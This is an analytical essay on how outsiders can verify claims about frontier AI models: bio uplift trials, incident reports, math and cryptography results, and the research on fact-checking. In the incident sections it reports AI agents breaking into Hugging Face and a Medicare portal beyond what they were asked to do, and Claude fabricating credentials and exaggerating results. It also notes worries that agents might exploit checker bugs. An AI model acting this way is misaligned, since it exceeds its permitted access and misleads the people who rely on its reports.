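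Tests on a computer produced a much more alarming result. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared beginners with and without AI on eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The two results are compatible, because knowing what to do in a laboratory is different from being able to do it. But someone who wanted to frighten or reassure the public could cite only the study that suited them and still describe it accurately.

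In a reply that Mowshowitz reprints, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also cited "concerning results in bio uplift trials" as a reason for the company's strong biological safeguards. If those trials used newer models, their results may well be right even though the public trial found no clear effect. To compare the trials, a checker would need to know which models and tasks were used, how experienced the participants were and how many attempts succeeded. A developer could publish all of this without explaining how to make a biological weapon.

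### A hacking campaign that one company described

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to run a spying campaign against about 30 organisations and broken into a few of them. It estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the work and that people stepped in for perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign.

Security researchers complained that the report had almost none of the evidence they expected. Kevin Beaumont, for example, pointed out that it contained no indicators of compromise. These are traces, such as the attackers' internet addresses or the fingerprints of their files, that other organisations can look for in their own records. Without them, nobody else could connect the campaign to attacks they had seen or independently judge whether China was behind it.

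Anthropic reported that it had notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities, so some outsiders could compare its account with their own logs. There can also be good reasons to share indicators privately, since publishing them shows attackers what to change. But the public still had to take Anthropic's word, and the company had to correct one detail almost immediately. It had written that the AI made thousands of requests per second, when it meant thousands in total, often several per second.

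The critics were right to ask for indicators, but these wouldn't have confirmed the most striking claim, that AI did 80% to 90% of the work. A victim's logs can show that someone broke in, and perhaps how fast, but not how much of the work AI did. The evidence for that was in Anthropic's records of what people typed and what Claude did in response. Even with those records, a checker would need to know whether Anthropic had counted steps, hours or something else. Anthropic also reported that Claude had invented some login details and exaggerated some of its findings to the attackers. That admission makes the report somewhat more credible, because it made the campaign sound less impressive.

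### Who kept the logs

A report of an AI incident is easier to check when the developer isn't the only party with records. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI published a statement on 21 July and Hugging Face published its own technical timeline on 27 July, according to *The Perilous State of Frontier AI*. Hugging Face could describe what happened to its systems, but only OpenAI had the agents' reasoning.

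METR's investigation filled part of that gap. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI for six days in total, according to the opening of their report, reposted by beSpacific (2026). Greenblatt (2026) explains in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI supplied about 1,300 transcripts, mostly from 7 to 13 July. The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board and 700 had joined the attack.

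This did not confirm OpenAI's whole account, because the agreement covered only how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together. It excluded the extent of the break-in and the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation. OpenAI had also defined the period, although agents had been using such message boards since May and the compromise of OpenAI's own systems continued after 13 July. Greenblatt still considers the access an excellent precedent. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* was much less impressed and wanted the kind of access that American investigators get after a plane crash. Both views have merit, because the investigators learned far more than outsiders normally do, but an airline would not get to choose the period that crash investigators examine.

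The Australian case shows how long an incident can stay out of sight. On 19 June an OpenAI agent that had been asked to research medical spending broke into a government portal for Medicare statistics and retrieved non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of emails and texts released in parliament:

| Date | Event |
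|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaches the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident after reviewing old runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address that the agency uses for tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September | The agency's staff notice the email |
| 15 September | They confirm that the flaw is real |

OpenAI took nearly eight weeks to find the incident and another four to report it. The government was slow too, since the prime minister's office didn't hear until nine days after the email. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported on 24 September that the government had made the breach public. The prime minister said OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*).

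The agency could confirm the flaw because it owned the portal. It was less able to check what the agent had been trying to do, or whether OpenAI had found every similar case among what the company said were billions of runs.

Such searches can miss incidents. Anthropic first looked through about 141,000 transcripts and announced three incidents on 30 July. It found the fourth in August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents again, but no others as serious. Finding all four known cases is encouraging, but a search that caught only 47% of cases would still find all four about 5% of the time (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). So even if the known cases were typical, the search could have missed about half of the others.

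The Decoder reports in *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* that METR wants companies to log these incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's investigation. This would help establish the facts, but people would still disagree about what to call them. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, objects that "rogue" treats software as if it were a person and hides more important issues. A fact-checker can confirm that an agent entered a system without permission, but "rogue" also implies something about motive, which is much harder to establish.

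### Checking a forecast of harm

Fact-checkers exclude predictions, and nobody can rate "there is a 10% chance of catastrophe" as true or false today. But people can check the premises behind the prediction and the forecaster's track record.

Anthropic's risk report makes its premises unusually clear by breaking its argument on misalignment into numbered claims. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* notes that the report's other two threat models, on automated research and on chemical and biological weapons, are less formal. But even the misalignment argument gives probabilities in words rather than numbers. The report calls severe, undetected misalignment "very unlikely" and says that the resulting harm is "somewhat likely" to be prevented. If those phrases mean 1% and 75%, and the other steps are ignored, the risk is 0.01 × 0.25 = 0.25%. If they mean 5% and 55%, it is 0.05 × 0.45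 = 2.25%, or nine times as high. Two readers who accept the report's wording could therefore disagree about whether to release the model.

Track records help when forecasters make many predictions whose outcomes can be checked. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 30 unrelated events a 10% chance and another gives each 1%. The chance that at least one event happens is 96% if the first forecaster is right, but only 26% if the second is. A forecast of a single catastrophe can't be tested this way until it is too late, so a checker has to use the same forecasters' predictions about smaller events.

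In the virus trial, for example, subject experts and people with strong forecasting records predicted that 12% of participants would succeed without AI and 27% with it. The real figures were 6.6% without AI and 5.2% with it. The forecasters clearly underestimated how hard the work is for beginners, but the trial was too small to rule out their prediction that AI would make success 2.25 times as likely.

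### Marketing or understatement?

Critics accuse AI companies of using warnings of danger as advertising, and also of playing the danger down. The first charge fits Anthropic's espionage report fairly well, since Anthropic also argued there that defenders need AI like Claude, which it sells.

Amodei answers doubts about Anthropic's motives by listing actions that lost the company money or political support, including applying strict biological filters, delaying Mythos and backing California's SB 53. He concedes that someone could find an ulterior motive for each. Mowshowitz doesn't think any of them were nefarious schemes, but suspects that other considerations forced Anthropic to act in several cases. A company's willingness to accept such losses is decent evidence that it believes its warnings, but it isn't evidence that the warnings are correct.

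The charge that companies understate danger is better supported for specific statements about their own current models. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed a warning threshold, although the company said they hadn't. The unpublished examples made Anthropic's monitoring look weaker, and OpenAI took months to disclose the Medicare breach. A company can also overstate and understate danger at the same time, by warning loudly about where the industry is heading while reassuring people about the model it currently sells.

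However, this record partly depends on who gets access. Evaluators such as METR ask for access to find dangers that a company has missed or hidden, and hardly anyone gets similar access to check whether a company has exaggerated. It would be equally useful for an evaluator to ask Anthropic for the records behind "80% to 90%".

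## Capability claims that outsiders have confirmed or refuted

Outsiders sometimes settle a claim about a closed model within days, without seeing the developer's records. Between October 2025 and November 2026, they confirmed two claims about AI in mathematics and cryptography and refuted a third. Each time, they checked something the model had produced or found rather than the model itself.

### The Riemann hypothesis

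The Riemann hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about the zeta function, whose zeros (the inputs at which it equals 0) govern how the prime numbers are spread out. It states:

if ζ(*s*) = 0 and *s* is not −2, −4, −6, …, then the real part of *s* is 1/2

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis. The announcement came with a four-page note and the proof's source code, but no paper (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*). The code was in Lean, a language for writing mathematics so that a computer can check every step.

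A Lean file contains both the statement of a theorem and its proof. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms, the definitions and the theorems it has already accepted. If the kernel accepts the whole proof, the stated theorem follows from the axioms, whoever or whatever wrote the proof. But the kernel doesn't check whether the statement means what mathematicians think it means. A dishonest author could define "zeta function" as something trivial and then prove a worthless theorem about it under a famous theorem's name.

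Checkers therefore had to examine the statement as well as the proof, as the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes. Alpöge had used the definition of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts in number theory had already vetted that definition. Volunteers wrote a separate file containing only that statement, and two programs confirmed that his theorem matched it exactly. The proof also uses only Lean's three standard axioms, which rules out the possibility that he added the desired result as an extra axiom.

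Outsiders checked the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in about a day. Andrew Sutherland of MIT logged his checks in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). On the day of the announcement, he had compiled all 175,187 files by 16:43 UTC, and Lean's kernel had accepted every one by about 18:17. A separately written checker, nanoda, accepted the full proof at 19:05. Michael Rubinstein reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that he got the same results on the University of Waterloo's computers the next day. By then dozens of people had compiled the code, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct.

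They used several checkers because the kernel could have a bug. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, writes that AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026, and that some people worried an AI agent might exploit one instead of writing a real proof. His own checker, con-leche, comes with a formal proof, relative to set theory, that it can't accept a false proof. It checked the whole Riemann proof in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 processor threads.

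Sutherland and Rubinstein both ran their checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, so Anthropic's own product helped confirm its claim. This matters little, because the results came from the checking programs. Anyone with a big enough computer can download the proof and repeat the check with a few commands.

Mathematicians can be sure that the Riemann hypothesis is true, but they can't yet explain why, because understanding the proof is taking longer than checking it. On 25 November Anthropic staff posted a version of about 76,000 lines, which passed Rubinstein's checks the next day. But his draft guide for human readers, already 265 pages long, still depends on thirteen hypotheses that it doesn't prove.

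### The attack on HAWK

HAWK is a method for signing digital messages so that the recipient can tell who sent them. Its designers wanted it to withstand quantum computers, and it was one of nine candidates in the third round of a contest run by NIST, the American standards agency. On 28 July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* presented an attack on HAWK found with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic also released a technical paper and working code.

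An attacker who recovers a HAWK key can forge signatures. HAWK protects the key by disguising a lattice, a regular grid of points in hundreds of dimensions. Mythos found a symmetry of this lattice that nobody had exploited. *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* (Straznickas and Weis, 2026) proves that an attacker can use this symmetry to recover the key by finding shortest vectors in a lattice of about half the original dimension.

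The code attacks HAWK-256, a small version of HAWK that the designers had offered as a target. According to The Hacker News (2026), the code should recover a key in about 3 hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server. It then signs a message and checks the signature with the official HAWK software. A sceptic can generate a new key and watch the code break it. The estimated work fell from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million.

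Nobody can run the attack on HAWK's two larger versions, which are meant for real use. The estimated work needed to break them fell from 2¹⁵⁰ to 2¹⁰⁸ and from 2²⁸⁸ to 2¹⁸². Anthropic wrote that Mythos had effectively cut HAWK's key strength in half. That is about right for the lattice's dimension, but the exponents, the usual measure of security, fell by only 28% and 37%.

HAWK's designers confirmed the attack and withdrew the scheme on 29 July, saying that obvious repairs, such as doubling its parameters, would make it uncompetitive. Their agreement is strong evidence that the attack works, since they had the most to lose. Anthropic had sent them the attack in June, so they had weeks to check it. Qtonic Quantum (2026), a vendor's newsletter, reports that a cryptographer independently confirmed the result within about five hours of its publication. Those five hours are a better guide to how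 quickly an outsider could check the attack, unless the cryptographer was one of the academics Anthropic had consulted in advance.

### Ten Erdős problems

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left behind hundreds of problems, which Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester collects on a website. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president for science, posted that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems".

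Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found existing papers that solved the problems, and "open" on his website meant only that he didn't know of a solution. Weil had deleted the post and OpenAI staff who had spread it had apologised by 20 October, when *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* (Nusca, 2025) described the episode.

The claim had become stronger as people repeated it. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* recounts that Mark Sellke, a mathematician working at OpenAI, had correctly described the problems as "listed as open" before Weil called them "previously unsolved". Lean would not have caught the mistake, because a proof copied from an old paper is still valid. Bloom could refute the claim because he knew what "open" meant on his own website and could read the papers GPT-5 had found.

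Scientific American reported that by early 2026 AI tools had helped to mark about 100 Erdős problems as solved, mostly by searching the literature. The first solution that the mathematician Terence Tao confirmed as an AI's own work dates from 4 January 2026. The Decoder reported that models were then succeeding in only 1% to 2% of attempts recorded in a new database, mostly on easier problems.

AI has since done what Weil wrongly said it had already done. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an AI had disproved the unit distance conjecture, a famous Erdős problem. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, a paper written with Tom Adamczewski of Epoch AI, Bloom describes AI's solutions to this and two other well-known problems as "a watershed moment". The paper presents a benchmark of 68 Erdős conjectures that were still open in August 2026. Bloom chose them for their difficulty and interest, and a model has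 to prove or disprove them in Lean.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October, and that OpenAI released many of the solutions at once. GPT-6 Astra answered one of the 17, a 1931 question that Erdős called perhaps his first serious problem, with a counterexample. Readers still have to trust Bloom that nobody had solved these problems before. But mathematicians have studied most of them closely for decades, so a forgotten solution is much less likely than it was for the ten problems in 2025.

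### What makes a check easy

In each of these cases, the claim was precise, the result was public, checking it took far less work than finding it, and the checker didn't need the developer's help. These conditions made the claims easy to settle but no more likely to be true. Weil's claim met all four and was refuted within days.

Along with the HAWK attack, Anthropic published a result that takes a lot of work to check. It concerns AES, the standard method for encrypting data, whose most common version scrambles a message in ten rounds. Mythos found a way to speed up the best known attack on a weakened, seven-round version by a factor of 200 to 800. The claim was fairly precise and the paper was public, so outsiders could examine it without Anthropic's help.

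Nobody can run Mythos's full attack on seven-round AES. It would need about 2⁸⁹ operations, which would take about 20 million years at a trillion operations per second, and the attacker would first have to get 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages encrypted. Anthropic ran a complete attack on a toy cipher and measured parts of the attack on real seven-round AES. Mythos had the main idea after about three days and the improved attack after about a week, but two researchers, neither an expert in cryptography, then took nearly a month to become confident that the method was correct.

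The cryptographer Matthew Green writes on his blog Cryptography Engineering (2026) that attacks like the one on HAWK are "extremely easy" to verify. He is less sure how real the AES speed-up is, since it exists only on paper. The result may well be right, but non-specialists have to trust the people who worked through the analysis.

A claim can also become easier to check when the developer publishes more. On 21 September 2026, OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* announced that an internal model had solved more than 100 long-standing open problems. The announcement didn't include the solutions, so mathematicians couldn't check them. On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 papers on 372 problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counted complete Lean proofs for 42% of the results. It reported, four days after the release, that nobody had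 yet confirmed that the Lean statements matched the original problems. OpenAI had also withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others.

Someone has to read the papers to check the results without Lean proofs, and few people have the expertise to do that. Outsiders still couldn't use the model, either. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), written by an independent group of mathematicians after a survey with over 600 replies, asks companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other scientists can't use. This request makes sense for claims about what a model can do, though mathematicians can check a theorem without the model.

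### How the result came about

A correct proof doesn't show how it was produced. The certificate from the Lean and Mathlib communities is for "Alpöge's proof" and doesn't mention Claude. One person writing 1,000 lines a day would need about 46 years to write the code, so its length is good evidence that a machine wrote most of it, but not evidence of who had the ideas.

Outsiders have Alpöge's own account of how he and Claude worked on the proof. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he says he steered the work, starting with an easier version of the problem and then moving to one that might let him combine two ideas. He says Claude made a vital suggestion near the end. His account is plausible, and he doesn't give the model all the credit. But he works for Anthropic, and confirming his account would require records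 of his work with Claude.

Anthropic says Mythos's attack on HAWK took about 60 hours and $100,000, and that the person in charge wasn't a lattice specialist and mostly gave project management advice. Outsiders can at least judge how much of the idea already existed. Two cryptographers, Daniël van Gent and Ludo Pulles, had shown that an extra symmetry would weaken HAWK, but not how to find one. Van Gent thinks only one modest step was missing. A person reached similar results later the same week, according to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). Mythos deserves credit for a step that experts had missed, but earlier work had already pointed to the right direction.

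The evidence about the process comes from different places in each case:

| Case | Human guidance | Failed attempts | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | Alpöge's account | Anthropic's records | Anthropic's records |
| HAWK | Anthropic's account | Anthropic's records; its announcement gives no count | Anthropic's estimate |
| Erdős problems, October 2025 | Account of the mathematicians who ran the searches, one of them at OpenAI | The same mathematicians' records | The same mathematicians' records |
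| OpenAI's release, October 2026 | Published prompts for ten proofs, OpenAI's word for the rest | OpenAI's statement that it tried about 4,000 problems | OpenAI's average of three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing per result |
| Epoch AI's Erdős benchmark | None, because Epoch AI ran the model without help | Epoch AI's count | Epoch AI's measurements |

OpenAI's figure of 4,000 attempted problems lets readers calculate a success rate. The 372 problems are about 9% of that total, and OpenAI claims full solutions for 63% of the 372, or about 6% of all the problems it tried. Still, OpenAI chose and counted the 4,000 problems itself.

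The Erdős benchmark shows how misleading a success can be when it is reported without the failures. In the official test, each model had one attempt at each of the 68 conjectures, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two, for $218 and $247, and four other models solved none. A company could truthfully announce that its AI had settled an open Erdős problem for $218. But with the failed attempts included, Astra's test cost roughly $20,000, or about $10,000 per solution. Adamczewski and Bloom made further attempts with larger budgets, which brought the total to five solutions for over $220,000, or more than $44,000 each.

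The same arithmetic could apply to HAWK. If Anthropic had spent $100,000 on each of nine other schemes and found nothing, the cost per successful attack would be $1 million. Anthropic reported several other attacks, so its success rate may be much better than one in ten, but its announcement doesn't give enough information to calculate it.

Epoch AI could measure guidance, failures and cost because it ran the attempts itself. Running them before Astra's release required early access to the model. Epoch AI has since published the Lean statements and the harness, so anyone willing to spend about $20,000 can repeat the test on the version now on sale.

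## What a published correction changes

After Thomas Bloom refuted the claim that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, OpenAI's Kevin Weil deleted his post. The episode doesn't show how many of the post's readers learned that it was wrong, or what they believed about GPT-5 afterwards. Researchers have measured these effects for corrections about politics, health and science, and their results support some guesses about corrections of AI claims.

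### How far a correction moves belief

In a typical experiment, some participants see a false claim and others see the same claim followed by a fact-check. Both groups then rate how accurate the claim is. Studies use different rating scales, so researchers convert the results to a common measure, the effect size *d*:

*d* = (average of the corrected group − average of the uncorrected group) / standard deviation

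Here a higher rating means a more accurate belief, and the standard deviation measures how much people's ratings vary. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.29 means the average person who saw the correction is more accurate than about 61% of those who didn't, compared with 50% if the correction had no effect.

In *Fact-Checking*, Walter and colleagues (2020) combined 30 studies with 20,963 participants and calculated an average effect of *d* = 0.29 for fact-checks of political misinformation. Fact-checks had less effect when they used a verdict scale, refuted only part of a claim, or dealt with campaign statements. Participants' existing beliefs, ideology and knowledge also limited their effect.

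The result for verdict scales is weaker evidence than it looks, because studies with and without such scales also differ in other ways. *The small effects of short user corrections on misinformation* (Altay, Andı and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem with expertise. Comparisons between studies suggest that experts' corrections work better than other people's, but experiments that change only the source tend to find that the content matters more. Somebody would have to test the same fact-check with and without a verdict scale to be sure that the scale weakens it.

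*The global effectiveness of fact-checking* (Porter and Wood, 2021) tested 22 fact-checks in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom. It used two of them in all four countries, which helps to explain why *Fact-checking works* (2024), a review by the Spanish fact-checking organisation Maldita.es, counts 28 experiments. The fact-checks reduced false beliefs by at least 0.59 points on a five-point scale, or about 15% of its range. Seeing the misinformation without a correction raised false beliefs by less than 0.07 points.

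A later experiment, *Correcting COVID-19 vaccine misinformation in 10 countries* (Porter, Velez and Wood, 2023), found a smaller effect. It showed 10,600 people false claims, such as that mRNA vaccines alter human DNA, and real fact-checks of them. The fact-checks made beliefs more accurate by 0.16 points on a four-point scale, about 5% of its length. Beliefs changed least among the third of participants who were most sceptical of vaccines.

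Porter and colleagues found no sign that the corrections made people more willing to get vaccinated. Their experiment could reliably detect only a change of 0.27 standard deviations or more, so it could have missed a smaller one. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that people who accept a correction will also act on it. A manager could learn that a developer's productivity figure was inflated and buy the model anyway.

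### The dispute over science claims

In a widely cited 2023 analysis, the psychologists Man-pui Sally Chan and Dolores Albarracín concluded that attempts to debunk scientific misinformation were, on average, "not successful". After they corrected some coding errors, their estimate was a *d* of 0.11, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.26. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues replied in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation* (2025) that this result came from pooling two different kinds of effect.

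Suppose people rate their belief in a false claim at 30 out of 100 before hearing it, 70 after hearing it and 50 after a correction.

| Effect | What it compares | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | Belief just before and just after the correction | 70 to 50, counted as +20 |
| Persistence | Belief before the misinformation and after the correction | 30 to 50, counted as −20 |
| "Debunking" | The average of the other two | 0 |

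The correction in this example undid half the damage, but its debunking effect is calculated as zero. Simmons (2025), in *Meaningless Means #4*, compares this to a dieter who wants to lose ten pounds and loses five. Averaging the five pounds lost with the five not lost would wrongly suggest that the diet had no effect.

Chan and Albarracin (2025), in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, estimate the correction effect alone at 0.39, with an interval from 0.28 to 0.50. Simmons analysed the same data with a different statistical model and got 0.48 for correction and −0.39 for persistence. So corrections made people's beliefs more accurate, but didn't bring them back to where they had been before the misinformation.

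Chan and Albarracin had good reasons for pooling the effects. Only 28% of the experiments measured both, and the analysis needed as much data as possible because its main purpose was to find out when corrections work better or worse. They also found signs that researchers had left studies of ineffective corrections unpublished, in which case the true correction effect is below 0.39. Even so, 0.11 is not a good estimate of how much a correction helps, and anyone deciding whether to publish one should use a figure slightly below 0.39.

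The two sides also disagree about how other researchers understood the analysis. Butler and colleagues examined 52 papers that cited it and counted 18, or 35%, as saying that corrections have little or no effect. Chan and Albarracin reread the same 52 papers and counted six. Much of the gap comes from papers that said the "debunking effect" was not significant, which is accurate under the term's special definition but misleads readers who don't know it.

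Simmons advises against citing any of these averages, including his own, because the studies behind them differ so much. The same objection applies to the 0.29 for political misinformation. The averages are decent evidence that corrections usually help, but a poor basis for predicting how much a particular correction will.

### What is left two weeks later

Porter and Wood still detected most of their effects more than two weeks later. In the vaccine experiment, 39% of the improvement remained after two weeks, though this narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.06). *Time is the fire in which message effects burn* (2026) reports two experiments, with 6,983 participants in total, in which the effects largely faded within two weeks.

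These results conflict less than they seem to, because an effect that has mostly faded can still be detectable in a large sample. For example, if an effect falls to 39% of its original size in two weeks and keeps fading at the same rate, it halves about every ten days, and 13% remains after 30 days.

In the second experiment in *Time is the fire in which message effects burn*, simple reminders made the correction easier to recall and significantly extended its effect. An evaluator who has corrected a developer's claim could try something similar by repeating the correction whenever the claim resurfaces, for instance when the developer compares its next model with the old one.

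### Can a correction do harm?

In *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, Wood and Porter (2017) tested corrections on 52 issues in five experiments with more than 10,100 people. They found no "backfire effect", in which a correction strengthens the belief it was meant to weaken, even though they had chosen the kind of polarised issues on which corrections would be expected to backfire. The political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler had reported the effect in 2010 among people whose politics made the false claim attractive, and many people worried about it for years.

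A correction could also spread a false claim to people who had never heard it. Ecker, Lewandowsky and Chadwick (2020), in *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?*, tested this in three experiments with 1,718 people, using claims chosen to be unfamiliar. After a week, people who had seen only the corrections generally didn't hold stronger misconceptions than people who had seen nothing, even though each correction was just the claim with a red cross and the word "FALSE". Fact-checkers therefore have little reason to ignore an obscure claim for fear of spreading it.

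Nyhan (2021), in *Why the Backfire Effect Does Not Explain the Durability of Political Misperceptions*, later argued that false beliefs last for other reasons, including continued cues from politicians and the media. The effects of a correction fade, while the people who made the claim may keep repeating it. This is a reason to persuade reporters not to repeat unsupported claims about AI, as well as to correct those claims for their readers.

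Fact-check warnings on some false posts may make false posts without warnings seem more accurate. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues reported this "implied truth effect" in 2020, and also found that "verified" labels on true posts could counteract it. Altay and colleagues looked for a similar spillover from comments that debunked only some posts, and found none. But a short comment from another user differs from an official warning, so this doesn't refute the original result.

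If the implied truth effect applies to AI claims, it could be a serious problem, because outsiders check so few of them. Suppose an evaluator tests three of the 40 scores in a system card and publishes a correction to one. Readers might assume that the other 39 had passed a check, although nobody outside the company had looked at 37 of them. Evaluators can easily remedy this by listing what they didn't test, as METR did for some of the evidence in its Anthropic assessment.

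Fact-checks can also change what people think others believe. In *Assessing How Fact‐Checks Influence Accuracy and Consensus Judgments*, Wack, Allan and colleagues (2026) showed posts about the 2024 Olympics to 680 people in the United States, France and South Africa, and asked about the posts again after the Games. They found no backfire effect, but people who had seen a fact-check of a false claim were slightly more likely to think the wider public believed the claim (*d* = 0.125).

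The largest effects in that experiment came from confirming true statements. Fact-checks improved people's judgments of these statements by 0.71 to 0.91 standard deviations, and the improvement lasted. The analysis was supplementary and covered only one set of sports stories, so it needs repeating. If the result holds for AI, confirming a surprising but true claim, such as the announcement that Alpöge and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, could improve public understanding more than refuting a false one.

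### Most people never see the correction

Laboratory experiments measure how a correction affects people who see it. In the vaccine experiment, participants who got a video couldn't skip it straight away. Outside the laboratory, Altay and colleagues note, few people look for fact-checks. Some large social media platforms have also cut back the systems that displayed fact-checks beside questionable posts.

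Suppose that only 5% of the people who saw a false claim also read the correction, that it affects them as much as it would in a laboratory, and that nobody else changes their mind. The average shift across the whole audience would then be a twentieth of the laboratory effect. Porter and Wood's 0.59 points on a five-point scale would become about 0.03, or about 0.01 if 39% of that remained after two weeks. The true figure could be even lower, because the people who look up a fact-check may already have doubted the claim.

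Replying under the original post reaches more of the people who saw it, but short replies have little effect. Altay and colleagues showed real Facebook posts about Covid-19 to 3,000 people in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom, some with a comment debunking the post. The comments reduced belief and willingness to share by 0.01 to 0.17 points on a four-point scale, and the change was often too small to distinguish from chance. Adding a link to a professional fact-check made no significant difference, though participants could see only a preview and couldn't click on it. In the United Kingdom, hardly anyone believed the false posts to begin with, so belief had little room to fall.

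Community Notes, X's volunteer system, reaches more readers because X attaches the note to the post. The University of Giessen's *Community-Based Fact-Checking Reduces the Spread of Misleading Posts on Social Media* covers 237,180 fact-checked posts and their more than 431 million reposts. A note reduced the further spread of a misleading post by 61.2% on average.

But notes often appear after most of the reposting has happened. If 80% of the reposts happen before the note, cutting the remaining reposts by 61.2% reduces the total by only 12%. A similar delay would be hard to avoid for AI claims. Epoch AI published its own score for o3 four months after OpenAI's announcement. A note written on the first day could have said only that nobody outside OpenAI had confirmed the score.

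The number of people who read a correction matters less when a few readers make the important decisions. If the 5% who read it include the officials writing a regulation or the executives choosing a supplier, it could matter a great deal even if it barely changes public opinion. Surveys of the general public can't show whether this happens, and the vaccine result suggests that even well-informed readers may not act differently.

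### Does the speaker become more careful?

A fact-check could also be useful by making people more careful about what they say. Nyhan and Reifler (2015), in *The Effect of Fact‐Checking on Elites*, tested this before the American elections of November 2012 on 1,169 state legislators from nine states where PolitiFact had a local partner. A randomly chosen third received three letters warning that a bad rating could damage their reputation and cost them votes, with examples of "Pants on Fire" verdicts. Another third received letters that said only that researchers were studying politicians' accuracy, and the rest received no letters.

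PolitiFact or the press challenged the accuracy of statements by 1.3% of the legislators who got the warnings, compared with 2.8% of the others. The warned legislators got about as much press coverage as the rest, so the difference was probably not just because they said less in public.

The evidence is weak, however, because PolitiFact or a reporter challenged only five legislators who got warnings and 22 who didn't. If they had challenged three more of the roughly 390 who got warnings, the difference between the groups would have been about half as large. The result was also statistically significant only in a one-sided test (*p* = 0.028), which assumes in advance that the letters couldn't make legislators less accurate. An ordinary two-sided test would give a *p* of about 0.056.

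Nyhan and Reifler also counted public criticism, not false statements. They acknowledge that legislators might have responded by making fewer specific claims, which would lower the count without making anyone more truthful. AI developers could do the same. A company that expects outsiders to check its success rates could call its next model "a big step forward" without publishing a rate.

Community Notes provides later evidence from far more cases. According to the University of Rochester, researchers studied 264,600 posts on X from mid-2024 and early 2025, comparing those whose notes had just qualified for public display with those whose notes had just missed. Authors were 32% more likely to delete a post when the note was public. The posts were otherwise similar, so the publicity probably caused the difference. The Giessen analysis found a much bigger increase in deletions, 94.3%.

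Both percentages are relative, so if authors would have deleted two posts in 100 anyway, an increase of 94.3% brings the total to about four. Deleting a post instead of correcting it keeps the claim from new readers but also removes the note, so people who saw the post earlier may never find out what was wrong. The figures also don't show whether the authors' later posts were more accurate.

#### How AI companies respond

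AI companies rarely document a specific response when outsiders find a problem. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by the Harvard research centre in November 2026, examined 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations from March 2023 to August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models. The researchers narrowed these down in steps:

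| Findings | Number |
|---|---|
| All distinct findings | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that may pose a credible safety hazard | 211 |
| Findings that also met the criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Significant-risk findings without a specific and proportionate public response from the company | 154 |

Companies publicly documented an adequate response to 25 of the 179 findings, or 14%. A response counted as adequate only if it was a specific measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and the company explicitly linked it to the finding.

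A developer that fixed a weakness quietly, or publicly without mentioning the evaluator, would be counted as not having responded, so the remaining 86% may include problems that companies fixed. In November 2026, for example, after the period studied, Anthropic announced that it had met its early-warning threshold. METR had suggested as much days earlier, but Anthropic gave its own reasons. METR may have influenced that decision a lot or not at all.

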